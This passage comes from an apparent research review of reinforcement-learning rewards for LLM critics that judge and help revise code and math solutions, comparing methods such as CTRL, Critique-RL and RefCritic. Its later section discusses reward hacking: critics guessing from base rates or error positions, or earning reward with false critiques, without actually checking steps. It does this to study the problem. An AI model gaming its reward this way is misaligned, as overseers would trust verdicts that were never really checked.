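They first tried PPO, which trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the text written so far. PPO then credits each token according to how the outcome compares with the prediction. On critiques, these predictions were unstable. The team attributed this to a critique's accuracy, completeness and tone working together, so that the network could not learn which parts had led to the reward. Akyürek and colleagues had found PPO the best option in their first experiments, but most of their rewards gave partial credit, which may have made prediction easier.

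So the team switched to GRPO, which needs no value network. For each draft, the critic writes eight critiques, and the generator revises the draft once per critique. GRPO still gives every part of a critique the same credit, and it can only average out the randomness in the generator's revisions over many groups, not remove it. The team trained on about 75,000 problem-draft pairs, made from 18,820 competition problems with four drafts each.

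### Repeated revision as a Markov chain

A user can repeat the loop, with the critic reading the revised program and the generator revising it again. Xie and colleagues model this as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The two states are a correct program and a wrong one. Each round has one probability of keeping a correct program correct and another of repairing a wrong one.

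Their "strong" critic starts with 10% of programs correct, keeps 90% of the correct ones and repairs 30% of the wrong ones. After one round the share of correct programs is

0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36.

A second round raises the share of correct programs to 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.516. The share keeps rising but never passes 75%, the point at which each round breaks as many programs as it repairs. The "weak" critic, which keeps 70% of correct programs correct and repairs 15% of incorrect ones, reaches 20.5% after one round and levels off at 33%. If both probabilities are 10%, each revision is just a new independent attempt, and the share stays at 10% after any number of rounds.

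In the team's simulation, an imperfect checker then picked one program from all the attempts. A strong critic with a weak checker did better than a stronger checker with no critic.

### Results with its own generator

The table shows CodeContests results with the unchanged Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. Both revision rates are calculated over all programs. The trained critics receive only the problem and the code, not test results.

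| Critic | Rounds | Programs that pass | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 1 | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained, shown test results | 1 | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| After SFT | 1 | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After RL | 1 | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Untrained | 5 | 9.21% | 3.76% | 2.42% |
| After RL | 5 | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

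The SFT critic had the same pass rate as the untrained critic. It repaired more programs but also broke more than a third of those that had been correct (3.03% of all programs, out of 7.88%). Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 3.4 points, about 1.2 from extra repairs and 2.2 from breaking fewer correct programs. As in RL4F, much of the benefit came from doing less harm. After one round, the RL-trained critic matched the untrained model that had seen the test results.

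The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 106.1%", which is the relative increase in pass rate from 7.88% to 16.24% after five rounds of critique. That is a gain of 8.4 percentage points, and about five programs in six still failed. Gains were much smaller on the other two test sets, which had higher starting pass rates. With the same generator and five rounds, the pass rate rose from 30.54% to 33.39% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.83% to 78.68% on the more basic MBPP+. On MBPP+, the pass rate was slightly higher after one round (78.84%) than after five. Xie and colleagues also paired the critic with GPT-4o as generator and tested its verdicts on JudgeBench, a set that extends beyond code.

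The CodeContests figures can also be used to check the Markov model. In one round, the trained critic kept 89% of the correct programs, close to the rate for the model's strong critic, but repaired only 5% of the wrong ones, compared with 30% in the model. If those rates had held for five rounds, 22% of programs would have passed. Only 16.24% did, which suggests that repairs become rarer in later rounds. Two likely reasons are that the programs still wrong after a few rounds belong to harder problems, and that the loop stops once the critic judges a program correct, even if it is wrong.

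### Verdicts, rewrites and slow programs

Xie and colleagues used the ordinary F1 score, which differs from the ProcessBench F1, to measure how well the critic distinguishes passing programs from failing ones. For each class, the score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of programs the critic puts in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of programs belonging to the class that the critic finds). The average over the two classes was 61.19 for the untrained critic, 68.55 after SFT and 69.10 after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the improvement came from SFT, whose example critiques contained verdicts based on real test results. The revision reward rewards a correct verdict only to the extent that the verdict influences the generator.

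After reinforcement learning, the critic scored 93.19 on one class of programs and 45.02 on the other, a large gap that the averages don't show. The paper's table gives the higher score to passing programs, but the labels are almost certainly swapped. Only about 8% of the generator's programs pass, and a critic could hardly do so well on the rare class while doing badly on the common one. If the labels are swapped, the critic is good at recognizing failing programs and much worse at recognizing passing ones.

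The trained critic also prompted larger rewrites. Xie and colleagues scored the similarity of each draft to its revision from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), after standardizing variable names. The average was 0.482 when the untrained model criticized its own work and 0.313 with the trained critic. They suggest that a willingness to recommend major changes may explain the better results. The critic may have learned some of this from the SFT hints, which recommended a fresh start for any program that failed every test. That advice can help without identifying any fault. Xi and colleagues saw the opposite tendency on school arithmetic, where a critic trained only on revision rewards encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone.

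On LiveCodeBench, the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.54% without a critic to 16.61% with the trained critic, but fell to 8.93% with GPT-4o as the critic. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive programs that take longer to run, and note that the pass rate still rose from 30.54% to 33.21%. But if timeouts count as failures, as they normally do, the share of programs that failed for other reasons fell from 58.9% to 50.2%, and only 2.7 points of that 8.7-point drop became passes, while the other 6.1 became timeouts.

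One critique the team published shows how this could happen. The problem asks for the number of substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The draft adds the number of substrings with at most k zeros to the number with at most k ones, so it double-counts substrings that meet both conditions. For the string "10" and k = 1, the draft gives 6, but the right answer is 3. A programmer could fix this by subtracting the number of substrings that meet both conditions.

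The critic correctly rejects the draft and mentions a problem with the overlap. It then wrongly claims that the draft fails to consider every substring, and recommends checking them all with nested loops. That method gives the right answer but takes much longer on long strings. If the test strings are short, the revision passes and the critique earns the full reward despite its false claim. If they are long, the program times out and the critique earns nothing, even though its verdict was right.

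### How much of the result belongs to the critic

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the revision reward in *SCOPE* and added a second reward for the quality of the critique. They trained a 7B code critic with GRPO, rewarding it when a fixed generator's revised program did better in the tests. They went beyond SFT because a critique can look sensible to a human reader and still not help the generator, as CTRL's table also suggests. On a newer version of LiveCodeBench, 39.4% of programs passed with this critic, 36.6% with Reflexion and 20.6% with no feedback. The reward may not explain all of the gain over Reflexion, because SCOPE's critic also started from a model trained to write formal proofs.

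Where no test suite exists, the trainer must check the revision another way. *ProCrit* (2026) addresses sarcasm detection in posts that combine images and text, where a labeled answer is available. It sends the critic's feedback to a fixed model and rewards the critic only if the revision visibly improves. Feedback that changes nothing counts as neutral, so that the critic doesn't learn to produce generic comments. For open-ended writing, one of the rewards in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) comes from a language model that compares the two versions without seeing the critique. This judge gives 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. This extends the method to tasks without a right answer, but the critic's reward then depends on the judge's preferences as well as the generator's ability.

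Critiques from the same model can earn very different rewards depending on the ability of the generator that uses them. Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues paired untrained Qwen coders of three sizes as critics and generators, with test results available to the critics. Critiques from the 32B model improved the 32B generator's pass rate by 50% in relative terms and the 14B generator's by 9%, but lowered the 7B generator's by 11%. The figures move in steps of about 10%, so each generator had probably solved only around ten problems. The exact values therefore mean little, but the differences between generators were still large.

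Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, take this as a reason not to use the outcome, such as test results, in training the critic at all. Their critic comments every 5 or 10 steps while a coding agent works for up to 150 steps on a real software issue. They argue that the final result of such a run depends more on the agent than on the critic, so they kept example critiques for SFT whether or not the agent had completed the task. A language model then picked the best and worst of ten critiques by correctness and clarity, and they trained the critic to prefer the best to the worst. These critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, raised the share of issues resolved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points across six larger agents.

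## Why does the revision reward fail on its own, and do combined rewards fix it?

CTRL's revision reward made its critic less harmful, but the critic's verdicts were hardly better than after SFT. In October 2025, Xi and colleagues looked for the reason in an experiment on GSM8K, the school arithmetic set, with Qwen2.5-3B as both generator and critic. They trained the generator to solve problems and to revise its solutions in line with a critique, and then froze it. For the critic's SFT they took critiques from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model of the same size, and filtered them by whether the revision came out correct. They then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, using one of three rewards:

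- The revision reward is 1 if the revision is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- The improvement reward subtracts the correctness of the draft from the correctness of the revision. A repaired solution earns 1, a spoiled one earns −1, and anything else earns 0.
- The correction-weighted reward is 1 for a repaired solution, 0.2 for a correct solution that stays correct, and 0 whenever the revision is wrong.

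With the revision and improvement rewards, the critic spoiled fewer correct solutions as training went on, but it barely got better at repairing wrong ones. Xi and colleagues call these critics conservative, because they encourage the generator to keep its answer. The correction-weighted reward produced an aggressive critic, which repaired more solutions but kept leading the generator to abandon correct ones. Final accuracy was disappointing in both cases. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

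Xi and colleagues suggest this happens because all three rewards depend on the generator's answers and not on the verdict.

### Why a one-sided critic does well

Suppose that half of the drafts are correct. If the critic endorses a draft, the generator leaves it alone. If the critic objects, the generator revises the draft, which keeps 70% of the correct drafts correct and repairs 20% of the wrong ones. Under the revision reward, a critic that always endorses averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50, and a critic that always objects averages 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. The correction-weighted reward reverses this order because it gives 1 for a repaired draft but only 0.2 for a correct draft that stays correct. Always endorsing then averages 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and always objecting averages 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.17.

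| Reward | Always endorse | Always object | Object only to wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Improvement | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Correction-weighted | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

A critic whose verdicts are always right (last column) has the highest value in every row, so all three rewards favour good judgement. But its advantage over the better one-sided habit is only 0.10 for the first two rewards and 0.03 for the third, which is hard to learn from because the rewards are noisy. For example, when the critic correctly objects to a wrong draft, the revision still fails four times out of five and the critic gets no reward.

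A slightly skilled critic has the same problem. Suppose it estimates that a draft is wrong with probability q. Under the revision reward, objecting gains 0.2q from possible repairs and loses 0.3(1 − q) from possible damage, so it raises the expected reward only if q is above 60%. The correction-weighted reward cuts the penalty for damage to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which lowers the threshold to 23%. An unsure critic, whose estimates mostly fall between 23% and 60%, should therefore endorse nearly everything under the revision reward and reject nearly everything under the correction-weighted reward. A verdict reward puts the threshold at 50%.

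The share of correct drafts matters too. With these rates, always objecting beats always endorsing when fewer than 40% of the drafts are correct. The 3B generator gets 66% of the GSM8K test problems right without a critic, so always endorsing earns 0.66 there, against 0.53 for always objecting. On CodeContests only about 8% of the drafts passed, so objecting could spoil few correct ones. This may partly explain why the same formula led CTRL's critic to prompt large rewrites and the GSM8K critic to leave answers alone.

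### The three rewards under GRPO

The revision and improvement rewards produced the same behaviour because they differ only by the draft's own result, which is the same for every critique in a group and so cancels out when the advantages are computed. It would have cancelled out in CTRL too. For example, suppose the critic writes eight critiques of one correct draft, and six of the revisions are correct. The revision rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75. The improvement rewards are six 0s and two −1s, with a mean of −0.25. The standard deviation is 0.433 for both, so under either reward the advantage is +0.58 for the six critiques that led to correct revisions and −1.73 for the other two.

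The correction-weighted reward is also almost equivalent to the revision reward. It equals the revision reward for a wrong draft and 0.2 times the revision reward for a correct one. GRPO removes the factor of 0.2 when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the critiques in each group share one draft, as in CTRL, GRPO therefore trains the critic identically under all three rewards.

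Xi and colleagues trained their own method with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) instead of GRPO. RLOO subtracts the average of the other rewards in the group from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The improvement reward is still equivalent to the revision reward under RLOO, but the correction-weighted reward is not, because updates from correct drafts become five times weaker and the critic learns mainly from wrong drafts. This matches the experiment, in which the revision and improvement rewards produced a conservative critic and the correction-weighted reward produced an aggressive one.

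### Verdict first, then revision

Xi and colleagues' method, Critique-RL, adds a verdict reward and trains in two stages. In stage I, the critic judges each step and then the whole solution, and it earns 1 if its overall verdict matches the known correctness of the final answer. The generator doesn't revise solutions in this stage. A penalty discourages drift from the SFT model.

Stage II starts from the resulting critic and uses the reward

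revision reward + β₁ × verdict reward,

with a penalty for drifting from the stage I critic. In the example above, the revision reward alone gives a perfect judge a lead of 0.10 over a critic that always endorses. With β₁ = 0.2 the lead doubles to 0.20, and the threshold for objecting falls from 60% to about 56%. With β₁ = 0.9 the lead is 0.55 and the threshold is about 52%. Xi and colleagues give 0.2 in their description of the experiments and 0.9 in an appendix on the choice of settings, so it is unclear how strongly the verdict counted in stage II.

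Like a localization reward, the verdict term also has none of the randomness that comes from the generator's revisions.

### What the two stages achieved

For the main experiments, Xi and colleagues trained the generator on about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions, and gave the critic 6,000 example critiques. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice algebra set AQuA. They compared Critique-RL with critics trained on the same problems by other methods, including Retroformer, CTRL and STaR. STaR repeatedly fine-tunes the critic on those of its own critiques that led to a correct revision.

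These are the results for the 7B model. Each cell gives the accuracy after one revision, followed by the accuracy of the critic's verdicts.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 / – | 75.66 / – | 63.39 / – |
| SFT | 51.84 / 67.59 | 78.77 / 79.42 | 59.45 / 68.67 |
| STaR | 54.06 / 69.71 | 80.52 / 81.03 | 57.87 / 72.18 |
| Retroformer | 52.34 / 68.03 | 80.82 / 77.05 | 63.39 / 70.56 |
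| CTRL | 53.86 / 71.42 | 81.35 / 83.44 | 64.96 / 71.66 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 / 85.20 | 87.72 / 90.43 | 65.75 / 78.09 |

Averaged over the three sets, Critique-RL raises accuracy by 9.0 points over the generator alone, and CTRL raises it by 5.1. The 3B models show a similar gap (9.4 against 5.8). On MATH, CTRL's revision reward did no better than STaR, which learns from the same information by imitation.

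The critic's lead over CTRL was much larger in verdict accuracy than in the accuracy of revised answers. On MATH, the leads were 13.8 and 4.5 points. On AQuA, they were 6.4 and 0.8 points, and 0.8 points is two questions on a test set of 254. Even when the critic correctly flags a wrong answer, the generator still has to find the right one.

A critic that endorsed every solution would have a verdict accuracy of 75.66% on GSM8K, because the 7B generator solves that share of the problems. The SFT critic was less than four points better. Critique-RL's 90.43% is a real improvement, and so is its 85.20% on MATH, where rejecting every solution would score about 54%.

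Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with a verifier that always identifies which answers are wrong, so the critic only has to give useful advice. Every method did better in this test, and Critique-RL still performed best. Its training had therefore improved the critic's advice as well as its verdicts. The researchers suggest that the two skills are related, so practising judgement also helps with advice.

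To check the critiques directly, they sampled 600 that had turned a wrong answer into a correct one and asked GPT-4o to grade them against reference solutions. GPT-4o found the verdict correct in 96.2% and rated 93.3% as high quality. So about one in 26 of these successful critiques had the wrong verdict and would still have earned the full revision reward. The sample excludes every critique that didn't lead to a correction, so it can't show how good the critic's explanations are in general.

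### How much each stage contributes

The verdict accuracy of the 3B critic on MATH rose from 66.5% to 78.7% during the 500 steps of stage I. Revised accuracy rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. Stage II added another 4.1 points of verdict accuracy and 2.7 points of revised accuracy. Xi and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| 3B critic | MATH: revised | MATH: verdict | AQuA: revised | AQuA: verdict |
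|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Without stage I | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Without stage II | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage II without verdict reward or drift penalty | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Stage II with improvement reward | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Stage II with correction-weighted reward | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |

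Without stage I, the critic trains on the combined reward from the start and scores one point lower on MATH, but its verdict accuracy is still 10 points above CTRL's. Most of the benefit on MATH therefore comes from having a verdict reward, and the order of the stages matters less. The full method trains for 1,000 steps, so if the version without stage I ran for only 500, longer training could explain part of the one-point difference.

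Removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from stage II has a clearer effect. On AQuA, the critic's verdict accuracy is 68.2% after stage I but falls to 61.6%, below CTRL, after a stage II that rewards only revisions. On MATH it falls by only a point. A critic can apparently lose the judgement it gained in stage I when nothing in the reward maintains it, as one would expect if the revision reward favours one-sided habits.

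The row for the improvement reward gives a rough measure of noise. Under RLOO, replacing the revision reward with the improvement reward should change nothing if each group of critiques shares one draft, because the two rewards then differ by a constant that cancels out of every update. The small drop, 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA, is more likely to be variation between runs. Xi and colleagues attribute it to the revision reward's closer match with the test metric, but a constant that cancels out can't have that effect. On AQuA the drop is as large as the loss from dropping stage I, so that column is weak evidence about the stages. The one-point loss on MATH is more than twice the drop there, but it's hard to be confident about it with a single run of each version.

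In Xi and colleagues' tests of the settings on GSM8K with the 3B model, changing the weight β₁ from 0.90 to 0.88 lowered revised accuracy from 75.89% to 74.60%, and changing it to 0.92 lowered it to 74.68%. They conclude that the method is not sensitive to these settings. But such a small change in the weight shouldn't matter at all, so a difference of about one point between two versions of the method is probably within the noise. Larger gaps, such as the 5.3 points between Critique-RL and CTRL on GSM8K, are harder to attribute to noise.

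Running both stages a second time raised the 3B critic's revised accuracy on MATH by 2.4 points to 51.0%, and its verdict accuracy to 86.5%. Each stage contributed again.

### Paying for a repair only after a correct objection

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, combine the rewards differently. They had found that a critic trained only with SFT could judge solutions fairly well and still barely help the generator to revise them. Their reward for a critique is

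verdict reward + λ × repair share.

The critic gets the repair share only if it rejects a wrong draft. The generator then writes eight revisions, and the repair share is the fraction that are correct. If two of the eight are correct, the critic earns 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 when λ is 1. For a correct draft, the critic earns 1 for endorsing it and 0 for rejecting it.

This combined reward removes the main incentive to endorse every draft. If half of the drafts are correct and a faulty one has a 20% chance of being repaired, always endorsing earns 0.50, always objecting earns 0.60 and judging perfectly earns 1.10. Perfect judgment earns 0.50 more than the better one-sided strategy, compared with 0.10 more under the revision reward alone. The combined reward still slightly favors objecting, because a correct rejection can earn more than a correct endorsement. Objecting has the higher expected reward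 once the critic thinks a draft has more than a 45% chance of being wrong.

Averaging over eight revisions also reduces noise. If a critique leads to a correct revision 30% of the time, a single trial has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the average of eight has a variance of about 0.026. But averaging can't show whether the critique caused the repair. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a 2026 paper on learning from a weaker model's critiques, objects to checking outcomes alone because a correct revision can follow a vague or irrelevant critique. It therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique also passes a separate check of its relevance and usefulness.

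With eight critiques per draft and eight revisions per critique, a single wrong draft can require 64 revisions. To save computation, Tang and colleagues set λ to 0 for the first 600 steps, so that the critic learned from the verdict reward alone, and then set it to 1 for another 300. They trained on about 120,000 competition-style problems, leaving out those on which eight sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. For each problem they kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution, so that the critic couldn't exploit an imbalance between the two.

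They tested what each part contributes, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both the generator and the starting point for the critic. The generator revises a solution only if the critic rejects it. The figures are percentages of correct answers after revision. AIME is an American competition for strong school students.

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
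| SFT | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5 | 21.4 | 54.3 |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The fairest comparison is between the fourth and last rows, because both critics continue from the same verdict-trained model and differ only in the reward used afterward. Adding the repair share raises the AIME 2025 score from 19.6 to 21.2, and the scores on the other two sets by 1.3 and 2.1 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 1.6 points is about half a problem, although Tang and colleagues average over many sampled solutions to each one. The gain is more believable because it appears on all three sets.

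Most of the gain, however, comes from the verdict reward. On AIME 2025 it accounts for 4.6 of the 6.2 points that reinforcement learning added to the SFT critic. In Critique-RL the verdict stage contributed less to revised accuracy, perhaps because its generator revises after every critique. When the generator revises only rejected solutions, a better verdict directly prevents it from turning correct solutions into wrong ones.

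The revision reward adds even less when the generator is stronger. Tang and colleagues repeated the training with a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which solves 49.1% of the AIME 2025 problems without help. Training with the verdict reward raised this to 55.1%, and the second phase, which adds the revision reward, raised it to 56.3%. The second phase made almost no difference on AIME 2024, where accuracy went from 73.5% to 72.8%, or on OlympiadBench, where it went from 80.4% to 80.3%.

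It is less clear whether training in stages works better than using both rewards from the start. The staged critic leads by 1.7 points on AIME 2025, but it trained for 900 steps. The run that used both rewards from the start probably trained for 600, like the verdict-reward run that Tang and colleagues compare it with. At equal length, the combined reward beats the verdict reward alone by 1.0, 2.3 and 2.9 points.

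Some evidence for training in stages comes from a very different task, critiquing generated web pages. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic on pages that can be run to check whether they meet each requirement. The critic spends its first 15 updates learning to judge requirements, then learns to give helpful feedback as well. On both benchmarks, this schedule beat training on judgement alone, on helpfulness alone, and on a mixture from the start. Judgement alone did better than helpfulness alone on one benchmark and worse on the other, so neither reward can reliably replace the other.

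### Rewarding the change between two answers

Another way to repair the revision reward is to treat spoiling a correct answer as worse than failing to fix a wrong one. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, do this for science questions, though they train the model that answers and not a separate critic. The model answers a question, receives a stock message that challenges, questions or supports the answer, and then answers again. One message asks the model to verify its reasoning. None of the messages contains information about the question, so the model has to decide for itself whether its first answer was sound.

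| First answer | Second answer | Ordinary reward | ReCrit's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1.0 |

These weights would have little effect in CTRL, where every critique in a group concerns the same draft. If the draft is correct, only two of the four outcomes are possible, and GRPO gives the same advantages whatever the two reward values are, as long as their order doesn't change. In ReCrit, a group contains several first answers to one question, some right and some wrong. If a group of four contains each outcome once, the ordinary reward gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. ReCrit's weights give about +1.15, +0.63, −0.30 and −1.48, so they most strongly discourage abandoning a correct answer.

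After training with the ordinary reward, a 9B model's second answer corrected a wrong first answer on 3.89% of questions and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3.72%, a net gain of only 0.17 points averaged over tests in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science. A reward based on the four possible outcomes (right or wrong before and after revision) raised corrections to 7.54% and lowered damage to 3.33%, a net gain of 4.21 points. Tuning the weights on those outcomes reduced the damage further, to 2.17%. Xu and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.1 for wrong-to-wrong outcomes encouraged useful second attempts, but a penalty of 0.4 led the model to change right answers more often and correct fewer wrong ones.

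The headline gain of 8.97 points comes from both the reward and a separate model that reads the question and the candidate answers and chooses the final option. Adding that model raised the gain from 6.43 to 8.97 points, but it also raised the share of spoiled answers from 1.68% to 4.58%.

When a group mixes different first answers, part of each reward depends on luck in the first attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) analyses a similar choice for a model that learns from its own revisions. Subtracting each first attempt's result from the revision's result adds noise roughly equal to the variance of a single attempt, which is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed. Subtracting the average of N first attempts adds only 1/N as much, or about 0.03 for eight. Subtracting a single result also gives a score of zero when both attempts succeed, so the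 model learns nothing from a correct revision of a correct answer. ReCrit avoids this zero score by giving +0.6 in that case.

### A neutral score for useless feedback

*ProCrit*, the sarcasm detector, also trains a separate critic. The critic's feedback earns +1 if the revision corrects a wrong label, −1 if it makes a correct label wrong, and 0 otherwise.

With only two possible labels, sarcastic or not, this reward is the same as the improvement reward from the GSM8K experiment. The training also uses GRPO on groups of critiques of the same draft. When the draft is correct, generic feedback gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get under the plain revision reward, and harmful feedback gets −1 instead of 0. Both scores are one point lower, so the advantages are identical and the neutral score can't discourage generic comments by itself.

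A graded verdict reward does change the training. The critic gives each draft a quality score s of 0, 1 or 2. It earns s − 1 if the draft's label is correct and 1 − s if the label is wrong, so a confident correct score earns 1, a confident mistake earns −1, and the middle score always earns 0. Unlike the verdict reward in Critique-RL, this lets an unsure critic abstain. If the critic maximizes only this term, though, it should abstain only when it considers the draft's label equally likely to be correct or wrong.

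The trained critic produced better revisions than an SFT critic on both main test sets, with ordinary F1 scores for detecting sarcastic posts of 83.1 against 81.5 and 80.7 against 79.4. Removing the graded verdict reward lowered the two scores by 0.9 and 1.1 points, and removing the feedback reward lowered them by 0.5 and 1.3. But removing a third term, which only checks the format of the critic's output, also lowered them by 0.7 and 0.6. The verdict and feedback rewards both seem to help, but the differences are too small to rank them.

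### Tasks without an answer key

Verdict rewards require a known answer, which many tasks don't have. For news summaries, Xi and colleagues replaced the answer key with a reward model, a network that scores text for quality, and rescaled its scores to between 1 and 10 to serve as reference scores. The critic also scores the summary. Its verdict reward is 1 if the two scores agree, falls in proportion to the gap between them, and reaches 0 at a fixed maximum error. If that maximum were 2 points, a critic that gave 7 to a summary with a reference score of 6 would earn 0.5. In Stage II, the reward also includes the reference score of the revised summary.

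After training, the critic's average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. Its critiques raised the reward model's score for the summaries by 1.12 on that model's original scale, compared with 0.25 for critiques from an untrained 7B model. The experiment didn't include a critic trained on revisions alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verdict stage. The critic also learned the reward model's preferences about summaries, including any faults in them.

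For open-ended writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* uses a single joint score instead of a sum of rewards. A language model reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together, then judges whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it and whether that part of the text improved. A judge that compared only the draft and the revision would reward an irrelevant critique if the revision happened to be better. The joint judge can withhold credit if it recognizes that the critique is irrelevant.

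## Does a trained critic check the step, or learn what earns the reward?

All the rewards described so far depend on a step number, a verdict or a revised answer, which a program can compare with a label or a test. A critic can get any of these right without finding the mistake in the reasoning. A model that earns more reward without getting better at the intended task is reward hacking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces several forms of reward hacking to a single tension between optimizing a proxy and reasoning well. Its literature search ended in April 2025, before DeepCritic, RefCritic and Critique-RL appeared.

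A critic has four main ways to earn the reward without checking the step. It can guess from how common errors are, solve the problem itself and compare answers, give the generator the answer, or reject a wrong solution for a false reason. Different tests catch different shortcuts, and few papers run more than one or two tests.

### Guessing from base rates and positions

Before training RefCritic with reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues tested a critic trained only with SFT. They collected about 10,000 critiques from a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, kept only those with correct verdicts, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on them. On AIME 2025, SFT raised verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the generator revised its solutions with the SFT critic's help, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

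Tang and colleagues found that the critiques often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning. The critiques averaged fewer than 500 tokens, about the same as before training. They tended to locate the error and then give vague advice or repeat what the problem asked for. The team doesn't say how many critiques had these faults.

The 80.6% may also mean less than it seems. The generator gets only 14.4% of these problems right, so if the test kept that proportion, a critic that always answered "incorrect" would score 85.6%. Tang and colleagues describe balancing correct and incorrect solutions in their training data, but not in this test. In their main experiments, they draw solutions at random from a pool of samples, which keeps the natural proportion.

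If this test did the same, two very different critics would both score 80.6%:

- One accepts 70% of the correct solutions and rejects 82.4% of the wrong ones, which gives 0.144 × 0.70 + 0.856 × 0.824 = 0.806.
- The other rejects 93% of all solutions at random, which gives 0.144 × 0.07 + 0.856 × 0.93 = 0.806.

A voting experiment in the same paper helps to distinguish the SFT critic from a random one. The generator writes 64 solutions to each problem, the critic discards those it rejects, and the most common answer among the rest becomes the final answer. A random critic would leave four or five solutions per problem, and voting works worse with so few. Even with eight solutions and no critic, voting got only 19.2% of AIME 2025 right, against 23.3% with 64. When the SFT critic filtered the 64 solutions, voting got 23.4%. On AIME 2024, the SFT critic raised the result from 16.6% to 23.9%, a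 gain of about two of the 30 problems. So it probably wasn't guessing at random, but the 80.6% isn't a reliable measure of its skill.

Tang and colleagues ran the same SFT experiment with a 14B model distilled from R1. This generator gets 49.2% of the AIME 2025 problems right, so a critic that always gave the same verdict would be right about 51% of the time at best. The SFT critic's verdicts were right 78.9% of the time, which guessing can't explain. Yet revising with its critiques raised the generator's accuracy only to 51.4%, slightly below the 52.1% it reached with its own untrained critiques. That difference is probably noise, since the SFT critic comes out ahead in the main experiments, 51.3% to 50.0%. In both experiments, a critic with fairly accurate verdicts gave the generator little help.

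Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts encourages guessing whenever correct solutions outnumber faulty ones or vice versa. RefCritic's balanced training data guard against this well, since a critic that always gives the same verdict, or one that judges by how hard the problem looks, is right only about half the time. Balancing only the dataset as a whole wouldn't prevent the second, subtler habit.

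A critic can also score well on an unbalanced test set without checking any steps. In the PRM800K test set that Yang and colleagues use, 2,078 of the 2,664 solutions contain an error, so a critic that always answered "incorrect" would be right 78% of the time. In their MR-GSM8K set, where 725 of 1,418 solutions are faulty, it would be right 51% of the time. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting separate accuracies for faulty and sound solutions. Xie and colleagues evaluated CTRL's verdicts with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes and also exposes a constant verdict. On a set with 14.4% correct solutions, a critic that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.92 on the wrong solutions and 0 on the correct ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.46.

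A critic can also earn a localization reward by guessing the step where first errors most often fall, and the ProcessBench F1 doesn't rule this out. Yang and colleagues chart where the first errors fall in DeepCritic's training data, but they don't report the score of a critic that always names the most common step, which would take almost no compute.

Guessing from a step's position alone is unlikely to explain most of DeepCritic's score, though. The version trained with human labels names the right step in 64.3% of the faulty MATH solutions in ProcessBench. A critic that always named the same step would match that only if 64.3% of the first errors fell at that step. A critic could also guess from the length of the solution, but the pattern it learned from PRM800K would have to hold for solutions by twelve other models.

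### Solving the problem again

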